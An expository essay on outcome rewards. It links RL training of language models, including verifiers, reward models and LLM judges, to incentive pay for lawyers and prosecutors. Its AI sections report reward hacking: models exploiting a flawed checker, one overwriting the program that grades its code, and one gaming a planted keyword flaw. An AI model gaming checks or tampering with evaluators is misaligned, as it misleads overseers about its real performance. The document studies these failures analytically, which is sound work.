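# Outcome rewards in professions where winning is not the same as being right

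## Rewards for results, and how a result can improve without the work improving

An outcome reward is a payment or training signal that depends only on the result of a piece of work, not on how the worker reached it. Examples would be a bonus paid to a defence lawyer for every acquittal, or a doctor's salary that rose with patients' ratings. AI developers use outcome rewards on a very large scale. A language model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones.

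An outcome reward needs a decider, a person or mechanism that settles whether the reward is due, such as a jury, a patient, a customer or a computer program. The decision is supposed to match some fact, the ground truth, such as whether the accused committed the crime, whether the patient is healthier or whether the answer is correct. A decider can err by rejecting good work or by approving work that is wrong. The second error is called a false acceptance, and it is usually worse for anyone who pays by results because it rewards bad work.

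### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, describe the method behind most openly available reasoning models. The model receives a question and writes a group of different answers to it. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if the decider accepts it and 0 if not. The training program then compares each answer with its group:

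advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the decider accepts three. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. The program then changes the model's internal numbers to make the word choices in the accepted answers slightly more probable and those in the rejected answers slightly less probable. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

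The calculation has no term for why an answer scored well. If the three accepted answers shared a sound argument and a confident opening line, both become more likely. As Gupta and Joshi put it, the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false acceptances. A lawyer on a bonus can plan for it, but a model can drift towards whatever is rewarded without planning to, wanting the reward, or having any notion that a decider exists.

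### Where the score comes from

To compute a verifiable reward, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This works where a correct answer exists. Lambert's lecture on training methods, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, treats human preference as what developers use when there is no correct answer, as when judging which of two poems is better. People can give a thumbs up or down or a mark out of five, but in most training they choose which of two answers they prefer.

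People are too slow to score every answer that a model writes in training, so developers usually put a learned reward model in between. This is a second model that predicts what people would prefer. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the standard version, which gives each answer a numerical score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

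Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers fit the scores to a large collection of human choices and then train the language model to score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), normally includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version, because the learned scores are only trustworthy for answers similar to those people compared. Liu explains in *Reward Learning*, a set of course notes, that this is because training optimises a reward and does not merely predict it. A reward model can look accurate on a fixed set of answers and still fail once training pushes towards the answers it overrates.

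An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output, often against a written list of criteria. It is cheap to run and can grade work that no mechanical check could, such as essays and medical advice.

These deciders err in different ways. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Such checkers typically reject right answers because of notation or format. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate on fixed collections of answers but easier to exploit once training began. Mechanical checks can also accept wrong work. In the survey, an automated attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample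 of software tasks. Still, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes outcome rewards on mathematics and code as less open to exploitation than learned reward models, and the error rates suggest the same.

### The arithmetic of a win

Call it a win when the decider accepts the work. There are two ways to win, by being right and getting credit for it or by being wrong and getting away with it, so the chance of winning is a sum of two parts:

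P(win) = P(right) × P(accepted if right) + P(wrong) × P(accepted if wrong)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same equation for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They illustrate it with a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With that judge, a model that is right 60% of the time wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. The win rate can then rise in two different ways.

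| | Right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wins | Share of wins that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% | 18% |
| Model becomes more correct | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 8% |
| Model becomes better at passing off errors | 60% | 90% | 60% | 78% | 31% |

The reward, which is the win rate, rises to 78% in both of the lower rows. In the first of them the model makes half as many mistakes as before, while in the bottom row it makes just as many and hides more of them. The bottom row is a clear case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designer wanted to encourage.

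The formula also gives the effect of each route on the win rate. From the starting point, one extra percentage point of correctness adds 0.6 points, which is the gap between the two acceptance rates. One extra point of false acceptance adds 0.4, the share of answers that are wrong. As false acceptance rises, the model gains less from being right. Once false acceptance reaches 60%, the gap is only 0.3, so another point of correctness adds half as much as before. Greater correctness likewise reduces the gain from false acceptance, and a model that is already right 80% of the time gains only 0.2 points from each extra point of it.

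One might hope to correct for the judge's errors. If the two acceptance rates are known, the formula runs backwards:

P(right) = (P(win) − P(accepted if wrong)) / (P(accepted if right) − P(accepted if wrong))

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With 78% wins and the original rates, it gives 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%, which is correct for the middle row. It also gives 80% for the bottom row, where the true figure is 60%. The estimate is wrong there because the judge's rates changed and the evaluator kept using the old ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in real data. On a set of biology questions, the gap between one judge's acceptance of right and wrong answers was 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. Applying rates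 measured on one model to both can badly distort the comparison, and in one such case Fiedler found that the better model was ranked below the worse one with high confidence.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that developers cannot, in general, tell from their training records whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Those records include the questions, the answers, the verdicts and the state of the model at every step. They have the same statistical pattern whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, because correctness affects the calculation only through the verdict. A person can still read the answers and check them, using knowledge that the records don't contain.

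Moya and colleagues also built a small demonstration in which a language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that passed the check. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to the test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the findings to guide the training, correctness reached 95.2%. The researchers had made the shortcut easy to find, and the model had practised it beforehand, so the 2.2% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary training. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended heavily on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness rose along with reward when one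 in ten was wrong, but fell from the beginning when half were.

At a given rate, false acceptances do more harm when they follow a pattern, because training can find and reinforce a consistent weakness, while random leniency mostly slows learning. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the verdicts on a random 40% of questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean scoring. Not every model is this robust, and a different one collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, researchers planted a flaw that made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. The model found the flaw, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without it.

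### Three ways to a better result from the same work

The bottom row of the table shows what happens when someone gets better at persuading the decider. The work doesn't improve, but the decider accepts more of the bad part. Some persuasion is fine, since a clear explanation of a right answer deceives nobody and can raise the 90% in the formula towards 100%, which adds up to six points of wins in the starting case. But the same skill may raise the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, and an outcome reward rewards both increases.

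Case selection means improving a success rate by taking easier cases and refusing harder ones. A worker who is right on 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and who takes equal numbers of each, is right 60% of the time overall. If the worker refuses enough hard cases that they make up only one in six, that figure rises to 80%, and the win rate under the same judge is again 78%. The worker's skill has not changed. An audit of individual verdicts would find nothing odd, because the judge is no more lenient than before. The evidence is in the refused cases, which the success rate does not count.

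A third way to improve a result without improving the work is to change when or how it is recorded. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, someone who is far short of the target, or already past it, has a reason to delay sales to get a head start on the next month, even though customers buy the same goods. A flat commission on every sale removes that reason. A cruder method is to tamper with the record itself. Holmström recounts an investigation of the Atlanta public schools, where test results had consequences for staff. It found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools, and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. Gupta and Joshi report similar behavior in an experiment where a small model could overwrite the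 program that evaluated its code. By the end, it did so in 99.9% of attempts, and it solved 1.2% of the problems.

### The same problem in the study of pay

Researchers in management and economics studied this problem long before anyone trained a language model. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) collects cases of organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. One insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid customers often kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Staff came to favour overpayment, an error that customers almost always accepted.

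Another of Kerr's cases shows how hard it can be to prove afterwards that a reward did harm. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who assessed whether a person was mentally competent earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. We cannot say how much of that figure the fees explain without knowing how many of those people really were incapacitated.

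Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a theory on the premise that most jobs have several parts and an employer can measure only some of them. A teacher can raise test scores and also encourage curiosity, but only the scores are measured. Paying for the scores may make the teacher work harder, but it also gives the teacher a reason to take time away from everything the test leaves out.

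Their clearest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. Finishing on time is measurable, while care and attention to detail are not. The builder will put in a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how it divides between the two. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on care, so the builder moves every hour to speed. If a renovation done without care is worth nothing to the owner, the best bonus is zero, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable. This result depends largely on the assumptions that hours move freely between the tasks and that the unmeasured part is indispensable. When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus can be worth paying, though a smaller one than if the measured task stood alone.

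A variant in Holmström's lecture is closer to the win formula. Real work and manipulation both raise the same measure, but the employer values only the real work. Suppose each activity costs the worker half the square of the amount done, and a unit of real work is worth 1 to the employer. A bonus of b per unit of the measure then leads the worker to do b units of real work and b units of manipulation. The joint gain, value minus cost, is b − b². At b = 1, the cost of the manipulation cancels the entire gain from the real work, and the best bonus is one half. The penalty in RLHF that keeps a model close to its starting version is a rough counterpart to this kind of weak incentive.

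In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, paying for what can be measured can make sense when effort on one task makes the other easier. If teaching basic skills well made reasoning easier to teach, a bonus for test scores would lead teachers to put more effort into both, and the employer should then pay a larger bonus.

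## Acquittals: what defence lawyers may do to win, and how they may not be paid

An American defence lawyer may try to win an acquittal for a client who has privately confessed, but may not accept a bonus for winning it. In the American adversary system, each side gathers and presents its own evidence and a fairly passive judge or jury decides, whereas in the inquisitorial systems of much of the world, the judge leads the questioning. The defence lawyer is therefore an advocate, whose job is to win for one side, whether or not that side is right.

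A jury that acquits has found that the state failed to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not that the accused is innocent. When the evidence is thin, an acquittal can be the correct verdict on somebody who committed the crime, rather than a false acceptance by the jury. A criminal trial therefore has two candidates for ground truth, what happened and what the prosecution has proved. Much of the argument about defence lawyers concerns which of the two they should care about.

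### Defending the guilty

The best-known modern justification is a 1958 report that Harvard law professor Lon Fuller and John Randall wrote for a joint conference of the American Bar Association (ABA) and the Association of American Law Schools. According to Ariens (2023), in *Lon L. Fuller and the 1969 ABA Code of Professional Responsibility*, Fuller took on most of the work. The ABA's 1969 code of ethics cited the report more than twenty times, more often than any other source. Within three years, 43 states had adopted the code as law.

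Fuller's main argument is that a judge who investigates alone has to make sense of the evidence while it is still coming in, and so forms a theory early and interprets later facts to fit it. Two advocates keep the question open for longer, because each has a reason to bring out whatever the other's theory leaves out. If lawyers refused to defend people who looked guilty, their private verdicts would replace the public one. But Fuller and Randall also wrote that an advocate does the job badly when the desire to win leads him to "muddy the headwaters of decision".

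The psychologists John Thibaut and Allan Lind and the lawyer Laurens Walker tested the first claim in 1972. They showed some students a series of cases that led them to expect guilt, then gave them an ambiguous case. The expectation affected the verdict less when two opposing advocates presented the facts than when one neutral person did. This supports Fuller's claim about hasty judgment, but it does not settle whether an advocate may cast doubt on something they know to be true.

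That question goes back at least to the 1840 London murder trial of Benjamin François Courvoisier, which *Cross-Examining the Truthful Witness* (Lawry, 1996) retells. Courvoisier was a valet accused of killing his employer, Lord William Russell. His barrister, Charles Phillips, believed him innocent and spent the first day attacking the prosecution's witnesses. One was a constable who had truthfully reported undisturbed dust on the roof next door, which meant that no outsider had come in that way. The constable had also falsely denied knowing of a reward. Phillips exposed this lie so thoroughly that the chief judge told the jury to disregard all the constable's testimony, including the part about the dust.

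Then Courvoisier confessed to Phillips but refused to plead guilty. Phillips consulted one of the judges, who told him to carry on and use "all fair arguments arising on the evidence". The next witness, Charlotte Piolaine, said Courvoisier had left a parcel with her containing silver stolen from Russell's house. Phillips was fairly sure this was true, but he still suggested that her hotel might be a gambling house and asked why she had come forward so late. The jury convicted Courvoisier anyway and he was hanged, but newspapers were still attacking Phillips nine years later.

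The American bar has moved towards Phillips's critics and then away from them. Lawry traces the change through three editions of the ABA's standards for defence lawyers. Under the 1971 edition, lawyers were not supposed to use cross-examination to discredit a witness they knew to be truthful. The 1980 edition dropped that sentence, and according to its commentary, a lawyer whose client had admitted guilt and did not plan to testify would breach a duty by holding back when cross-examining the prosecution's witnesses. By 1991 the standard was only that knowing a witness to be truthful does not rule out cross-examination. Lawry regrets all this and would leave the matter to lawyers' conscience, since no rule could cover the variety of cases.

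### Freedman's three questions and the replies

The most influential defender of the later view was the law professor Monroe Freedman. In a 1966 lecture, he asked whether a defence lawyer may discredit a witness known to be truthful, put on the stand a client who is going to lie, and give legal advice that may tempt a client to lie. He was prepared to answer yes to all three. Several judges, including Warren Burger, tried to have him disbarred for the lecture. Freedman reports in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* (2008) that the charges were dropped after four months of hearings and deliberation.

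Freedman's best example of discrediting a truthful witness involves an innocent client. A man is accused of committing a street robbery at eleven at night. He tells his lawyer that he was a block away five minutes earlier, walking in the other direction. One witness wrongly identifies him as the robber. A second witness, an elderly woman with glasses, correctly says that she saw him a block away, which makes the false identification more believable. If the lawyer makes her look unreliable, the jury is less likely to believe the truth about where the man was, but more likely to reach the right verdict.

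The example shows that misleading a jury about a detail can help it get the main question right. But the same cross-examination works equally well for a guilty client, and then the jury gets both the detail and the verdict wrong. Freedman's position on guilty clients rests on a further argument about confidences. If lawyers held back because a client had confessed, clients would learn to confess nothing, and an innocent client who had been near the scene would keep quiet about it too.

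Freedman reasoned about perjury in the same way. A lawyer has to learn everything, keep it secret and be honest with the court, but cannot do all three when a client intends to lie. Freedman gave up honesty with the court. Canadian Lawyer (2015) summarises his advice as making every effort to talk the client out of lying and, if that fails, saying nothing. Freedman argued that a lawyer who had to report the lie would avoid hearing the truth beforehand, and so couldn't try to dissuade the client. This is a plausible prediction about what clients tell their lawyers, but Freedman had no measurements to support it. Gillers (2006), in *Monroe Freedman's Solution to the Criminal Defense Lawyer's Trilemma Is Wrong*, rejects the solution both as policy and as constitutional law.

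All three answers rest on a view of what trials are for. Freedman argues that an essential function of the adversary system is to maintain a free society with individual rights at its centre, so the system does not have to be justified by whether it finds the truth. In 1975 Marvin Frankel, a judge, had called for reforms that would give truth more weight. Freedman saw this as a threat to the Constitution, and Frankel replied that he wanted to reform the adversary system, not abolish it. Lawry's more exact objection is that Freedman treats the adversary system, the constitutional rights of the accused and the ethical duties of lawyers as if they were one thing. A right to counsel does not settle what counsel may do, and most of those constitutional rights do not apply in a civil case between two companies.

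The philosopher David Luban accepted part of Freedman's conclusion for a different reason. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), he found the usual arguments that the adversary system finds truth or protects rights better than the alternatives weak. Nobody can check the claim about truth against ordinary trials, because there is no independent record of the correct verdict. He concluded that the system is not clearly worse than others and would be hard to replace, which justifies keeping it but is a poor excuse for a lawyer who harms somebody by trickery. Luban made an exception for criminal defence, where one person faces the state and making the state's job harder protects everyone from abuse of its power. He did not extend the exception to humiliating a truthful complainant in a rape case, who also needs protection. Lawry notes that Freedman stopped taking such cases because he could no longer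 bring himself to conduct the cross-examination, though he still thought it was the lawyer's duty.

William Simon, another legal scholar, attacked Luban's exception in *The Ethics of Criminal Defense* (1993). Simon argued that most prosecutors are overworked and do not much resemble an overwhelming state. He also argued that deceptive tactics that free guilty clients do little to restrain official abuse, while harming victims and other defendants. He wanted lawyers to ask in each case what would serve justice. Aggressive tactics might then be right for a client who faces a grossly excessive sentence but wrong for one who does not.

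Simon is persuasive about the overworked prosecutor, and Luban conceded a good deal of the factual picture in a reply the same year. The weak point in Simon's argument is its reliance on the lawyer's judgment. Phillips was wrong about Courvoisier until the confession, and a lawyer who wrongly concludes that a client is guilty may hold back without anyone noticing. A jury's mistake at least happens in public, after both sides have spoken. This seems a good reason to let lawyers test every part of the prosecution's case whatever they privately believe, but a much weaker reason to let them suggest things they know to be false.

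### What the Model Rules allow

The ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct (1983) set roughly the same limit, and most states have based their own binding rules on them. ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a training pack for company lawyers, reprints the Model Rules with the official comments.

Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims and defences but makes an exception for criminal cases. A defence lawyer may always make the state prove every element of the crime, even when the client has confessed in private and the lawyer has no contrary story to offer. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.1* makes this a duty in Washington, D.C., if the client chooses a trial.

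Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the court, or offer evidence that the lawyer knows to be false. A lawyer who later learns that important evidence was false must try to get the client to correct it and, as a last resort, tell the court, even if that reveals a confidence. Lawyers must also point out binding legal authority against their case if the other side has missed it, but they have no general duty to volunteer damaging facts.

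The duty applies only when a lawyer "knows" that testimony is false. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *False Testimony by a Non Client Witness* (2025) explains that neither suspicion nor a personal belief that a witness is lying is enough, though a court can infer knowledge from the circumstances. With most witnesses, a lawyer who reasonably believes that the testimony is false may refuse to present it. But if the accused decides to testify, the lawyer must allow it unless the lawyer knows that the testimony will be false. This protects clients from lawyers who judge them too quickly, but it also gives lawyers a reason to avoid questions whose answers would give them that knowledge. Freedman predicted this problem, and the warning in the comments against ignoring an obvious falsehood only partly addresses it.

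Some places have tried a compromise for the accused who insists on lying. D.C. Bar rules let the lawyer put such a client on the stand to testify in narrative form, without questions designed to draw out the lie, and forbid the lawyer to rely on the lie in the closing speech. An ABA ethics committee rejected this approach in 1987, but according to *False Testimony in Criminal Cases*, it remains available in some jurisdictions for constitutional reasons. The approach is awkward because any juror who knows the practice can infer from the lawyer's silence that the client is lying.

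Rule 3.4 forbids lawyers to destroy or falsify evidence, coach a witness to lie, or offer a witness an unlawful inducement. They also may not tell the jury that they personally believe the client is innocent. One of the charges against Phillips was that he did this after hearing the confession. Phillips denied the charge. The ban removes a form of persuasion that works as well for false claims as for true ones, because a jury may trust a confident lawyer without learning anything about the case.

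Washington State Bar News' *Fair Pay* (2025) traces the present wording of the limits on paying witnesses to the ABA's code of 1969 and a canon of 1928. Lawyers may cover a witness's expenses and pay an expert for the work, but the comments on the rule note that in most jurisdictions an expert's fee may not depend on who wins. The *Oregon Rules of Professional Conduct* (2022) ban any payment to a witness that depends on the content of the testimony or the outcome of the case. *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, an extract from the older ABA code, explains that witnesses should be free of financial inducements to say anything but the truth. Jurors know that a lawyer takes a side and can discount what they hear, but they have no such warning about a witness whose pay depends on the verdict.

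### Whiteside's gun

In *Nix v. Whiteside* (Burger, 1986), the US Supreme Court had to decide how far a lawyer may go to stop a client from lying. In February 1977 Emanuel Whiteside went with two others to Calvin Love's flat in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, looking for marijuana. An argument broke out, Love told his girlfriend to get his "piece", and Whiteside stabbed him to death.

Whiteside claimed self-defence. For months he told his lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he had not seen a gun but was convinced that Love had one. None of his companions had seen one either. According to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Robinson explained that self-defence did not require Whiteside to have seen a gun, only to have reasonably believed that Love had one nearby. About a week before the trial, Whiteside changed his account and said he had seen something "metallic" in Love's hand. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted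 his explanation: "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

Whiteside's honest story might have been a complete defence in law, but he thought jurors would want to hear about a gun. Someone with a good case can have the same reason to lie as someone with a bad one if the people deciding are likely to expect more than the law requires.

Robinson said he would tell the court it was perjury if Whiteside testified to this, and would try to withdraw from the case. Whiteside gave the original version on the stand, admitting under cross-examination that he had seen no gun, and the jury convicted him of second-degree murder. He then argued that Robinson's threat had deprived him of his constitutional right to a lawyer's help. A federal appeals court agreed. Prosecutors from 37 states joined Iowa in asking the Supreme Court to reverse that decision, while the national association of criminal defence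 lawyers argued that a lawyer might withdraw but should never reveal a client's lie.

All nine justices ruled against Whiteside. To succeed, he had to show that his lawyer had failed professionally and that the failure had damaged his defence in a way the law recognises. Burger, by then Chief Justice, found neither. He concluded that Robinson had broken no duty and that Whiteside had lost only the chance to commit perjury. Burger, one of the judges who had wanted Freedman disbarred, was now writing the leading opinion on Freedman's second question, twenty years after Freedman's lecture.

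*Nix v. Whiteside* held only that the Constitution does not give an accused person a right to a lawyer's help with perjury. As Justice Brennan pointed out in a separate opinion, the Court could not tell the states which ethical rule to adopt. The case was also easy in one respect, because Whiteside had more or less said why he was changing his story. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, warned that a client who remembers something new may be telling the truth, and that a lawyer who feels certain otherwise can be mistaken.

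### Why the fee may not depend on the verdict

Under Rule 1.5, a lawyer may charge a contingent fee, one that depends on the outcome, in most kinds of case. The fee is typically a share of whatever the client recovers, set out in a signed agreement. Rule 1.5(d) prohibits contingent fees for defending a criminal case, and in a divorce it prohibits fees that depend on obtaining the divorce or on the size of the settlement. The criminal ban seems firmer, since the D.C. Bar rules permit contingent fees in family cases but still prohibit them for criminal defence.

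The official comments give no reason for the criminal ban, but their general principle that a fee agreement must not tempt the lawyer to act against the client's interest would supply one. Most criminal cases end in a guilty plea, which earns nothing for a lawyer who is paid only for an acquittal. Suppose a client has a 40% chance of acquittal, faces ten years if convicted, and can plead guilty in return for two. A trial means six years in prison on average, so most clients would take the plea. A lawyer who earns $20,000 for an acquittal and nothing otherwise can expect $8,000 from a trial and nothing from the plea.

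In a civil claim for money, client and lawyer share the award, so their interests are closer, though not identical. If more work would add $30,000 to the likely award and cost the lawyer $15,000 in time, the client would want it done, but a lawyer on a one-third share would gain only $10,000 and would rather settle now. Both still prefer a larger award to a smaller one, whereas an acquittal fee gives the lawyer a reason to oppose a plea that may be the client's best available result.

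Civil clients also need contingent fees more than criminal defendants do. An injured person with no savings can pay a lawyer out of the money the case may bring in. An acquittal brings in no money, and since 1963 the states have had to provide a lawyer for people accused of serious crimes who cannot afford one. The ban does disadvantage defendants who can pay something, because a fee due only on acquittal would insure them against paying for a failed defence.

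A large bonus for acquittal might also encourage perjury and bribery, as people often add, but the rules already allow a bonus as large as a third of a $10 million civil award. The argument therefore works only if a wrong verdict matters more in criminal cases. *The Difference in Criminal Defense* illustrates the difference in stakes with a conversation between two lawyers. One has misjudged a case and left a client facing thirty years in prison. The other remembers a similar error of her own and adds, "Thank God it was just money."

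Contingent fees also lead lawyers to turn down cases they are likely to lose. In civil work this is partly useful because it keeps weak claims out of court. But defence lawyers who depended on acquittal fees would turn down people with strong evidence against them, including some who were innocent, and prosecutors would soon learn to treat a refusal as an expert opinion that the person was guilty.

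The ban weakens the link between the verdict in a case and the lawyer's income from that case. Lawyers still gain from winning, because those who win acquittals become known for it and can charge the next client a higher fixed fee. Fixed fees can also reward doing too little work, and hourly fees can reward doing too much.

### Whether two partisans find the truth

Economists have worked out conditions under which self-interested parties will reveal the facts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts begin with a single party who may withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can check every claim. For example, a seller may have a machine with ten parts and be able to prove that any sound part is sound. A sceptical buyer assumes that every part the seller does not vouch for is broken. A seller with nine sound parts will therefore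 prove that all nine are sound, since staying silent about one would cost money. The same holds for any number of sound parts, so the buyer learns the condition of every part without hearing from a rival party.

Having opposing parties matters when the judge is less shrewd. Suppose the full facts would lead a court to award $60,000. If a credulous judge is leaning towards $80,000, the defendant gains by producing evidence that would lower the figure, and if the judge is leaning towards $40,000, the claimant gains by producing evidence that would raise it. The judge can still reach the right figure without drawing any conclusions from silence, as long as for every wrong decision there is somebody who would prefer the right one and has the evidence to prove it.

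In the first version of the argument, a seller has to talk because buyers read silence sceptically. Criminal trials deliberately restrict that inference. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that neither prosecutor nor judge may invite the jury to treat an accused person's silence as evidence of guilt. The second version requires both sides to have the evidence, and the defence often has little money to look for it. Prosecutors must, however, hand over evidence that favours the accused, because their role is to see justice done and not simply to win.

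Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have their information. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), ask who will gather it. A simplified version of their model has two opposing causes, say a higher award and a lower one. An investigation into either cause costs $1,000 and has a 30% chance of finding evidence. If evidence appears for only one cause, the court moves in that direction. If it appears for both or for neither, the court stays in the middle. The employer sees only the decision, so it can base pay only on that.

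Suppose that one neutral investigator handles both causes, each search costs $1,000, and the investigator earns a fee whenever the court moves in either direction. One search gives a 30% chance of the fee. Two searches give 42%, because the findings cancel out when both succeed. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the fee must be at least $8,333 to cover its cost. Also paying the fee when the court does not move would not help, since that would reward an investigator who had done nothing. Suppose instead that there are two advocates, each paid only when the court moves their way. Each has a 21% chance of the fee after searching (0.3 × 0.7) and none otherwise, so a fee of $4,762 is enough. On average the advocates cost $2,000 in total and the neutral investigator $3,500. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the neutral investigator's second search would not raise the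 chance of earning the fee, so no fee would be large enough to justify it.

This is a real argument for paying people to take sides, and even for paying them by results, which Rule 1.5 forbids in criminal defence. But it depends on the evidence being genuine. In the model, an advocate can win only by searching, so a larger fee produces more searching. If advocates could forge evidence without cost or risk, one who had searched and found nothing could still win whenever the rival had also found nothing, which happens 70% of the time. With a fee of $4,762, the forgery would be worth about $3,333, over three times the cost of an honest search. The fee would then reward forgery as well as searching, as in Holmström's model of manipulation. Actual courts come close to the model's assumption of genuine evidence only because of Rules 3.3 and 3.4, which work only as well as courts can detect breaches.

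The other weak assumption is that the sides are evenly matched. James Anderson and Paul Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), compared poor murder defendants in Philadelphia, where roughly one in five got a public defender more or less at random and the others got private lawyers appointed by the court. The public defenders' clients had a conviction rate 19% lower, and their expected time in prison was 24% shorter. Guilt cannot have differed much between groups formed this way, so a good part of the gap must come from the lawyers. The study cannot show which group's verdicts were more accurate. When one side is missing entirely, the Model Rules change the advocate's job by requiring a lawyer who asks a judge for an emergency order to disclose all the material facts, including those that hurt the client's case.

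Experiments can get round Luban's complaint about the missing answer sheet, because the experimenter knows the facts. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had participants gather facts as lawyers, some working for one side and some for the court, and controlled how many of those facts were favourable. Partisans whose early findings went against their client searched harder than neutral investigators did, which is the extra effort Dewatripont and Tirole would predict. But partisans with a strong case did not search harder, so the combined evidence made a lopsided case look more even than it was. This helps defendants who look guilty, whether or not they are.

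Michael Block and colleagues compared the two procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). One party to a dispute knew a damaging fact and had a reason to hide it. In the adversarial version the parties asked the questions, and in the inquisitorial version the decider did. Questioning by the decider uncovered the fact more often when the opponent had no inkling of it, but questioning by the parties worked better when the opponent had a clue, presumably because the opponent then knew what to ask.

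## Convictions: prosecutors, crime laboratories and a model trained to persuade jurors

American prosecutors argue for one side, as defence lawyers do, but the law also makes them responsible for reaching the right result. The classic statement of this duty comes from *Berger v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for conspiring to pass counterfeit notes. The prosecutor had attributed to witnesses things they had not said and hinted, without proof, that people had told him things out of court. Justice Sutherland wrote that the government's interest in a criminal case is that justice be done, and that a prosecutor may strike "hard blows" but not "foul ones". He added that jurors expect prosecutors to meet this duty, so an improper hint from one carries weight when it should carry none.

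The American Bar Association's *Rule 3.8 Special Responsibilities of a Prosecutor* bars prosecutors from pursuing a charge that they know lacks probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the accused committed the crime. It also requires them to hand over evidence that favours the accused.

### Paying for convictions

In 2010 Carol Chambers, the district attorney of Arapahoe County, Colorado, began paying bonuses for convictions. According to the ABA Journal's *Defense Lawyer Subpoenas Docs Detailing Prosecutor’s Cash Bonuses for Convictions*, felony prosecutors qualified if they had tried at least five cases and won convictions in at least 70% of them. Plea bargains and mistrials did not count, and Chambers exempted prosecutors who handled complex trials. The average bonus was $1,100. The ABA Journal's *DA Offers Cash Rewards for Prosecutors Who Hit Conviction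 Goals* reports that two deputies got $3,000 and that the district's felony conviction rate was 69%.

The standard gives prosecutors a reason to prefer some outcomes in specific cases, though Chambers told the Denver Post that it "does not in any way encourage any outcome in any specific case". Bennett and Bennett's *In Your Face Brett Ligon* (2011), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, quotes her defence with some scorn. A prosecutor who has won four trials out of five is at 80%, and one more loss would bring that down to 67%, too low for the bonus. If the sixth case is doubtful, the safe course is to drop it or offer a plea deal so generous that the defendant accepts, as even an innocent one might. A prosecutor who has won three out of five needs two more wins to reach 71%. The easiest wins are cases with overwhelming evidence, which would normally end in a plea. Since pleas don't count,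 this prosecutor gains by offering terms bad enough to be refused. Public defenders worried that the bonuses would push cases to trial in this way. Both prosecutors can earn the bonus by choosing which cases to try, without misleading a jury.

It is unclear whether any prosecutor did these things. Chambers said her staff did not know before December that conviction rates would affect their year-end bonuses. If so, the scheme is very unlikely to have changed the first year's trials. She also said that none of them expected a bonus in the following two years because of budget problems.

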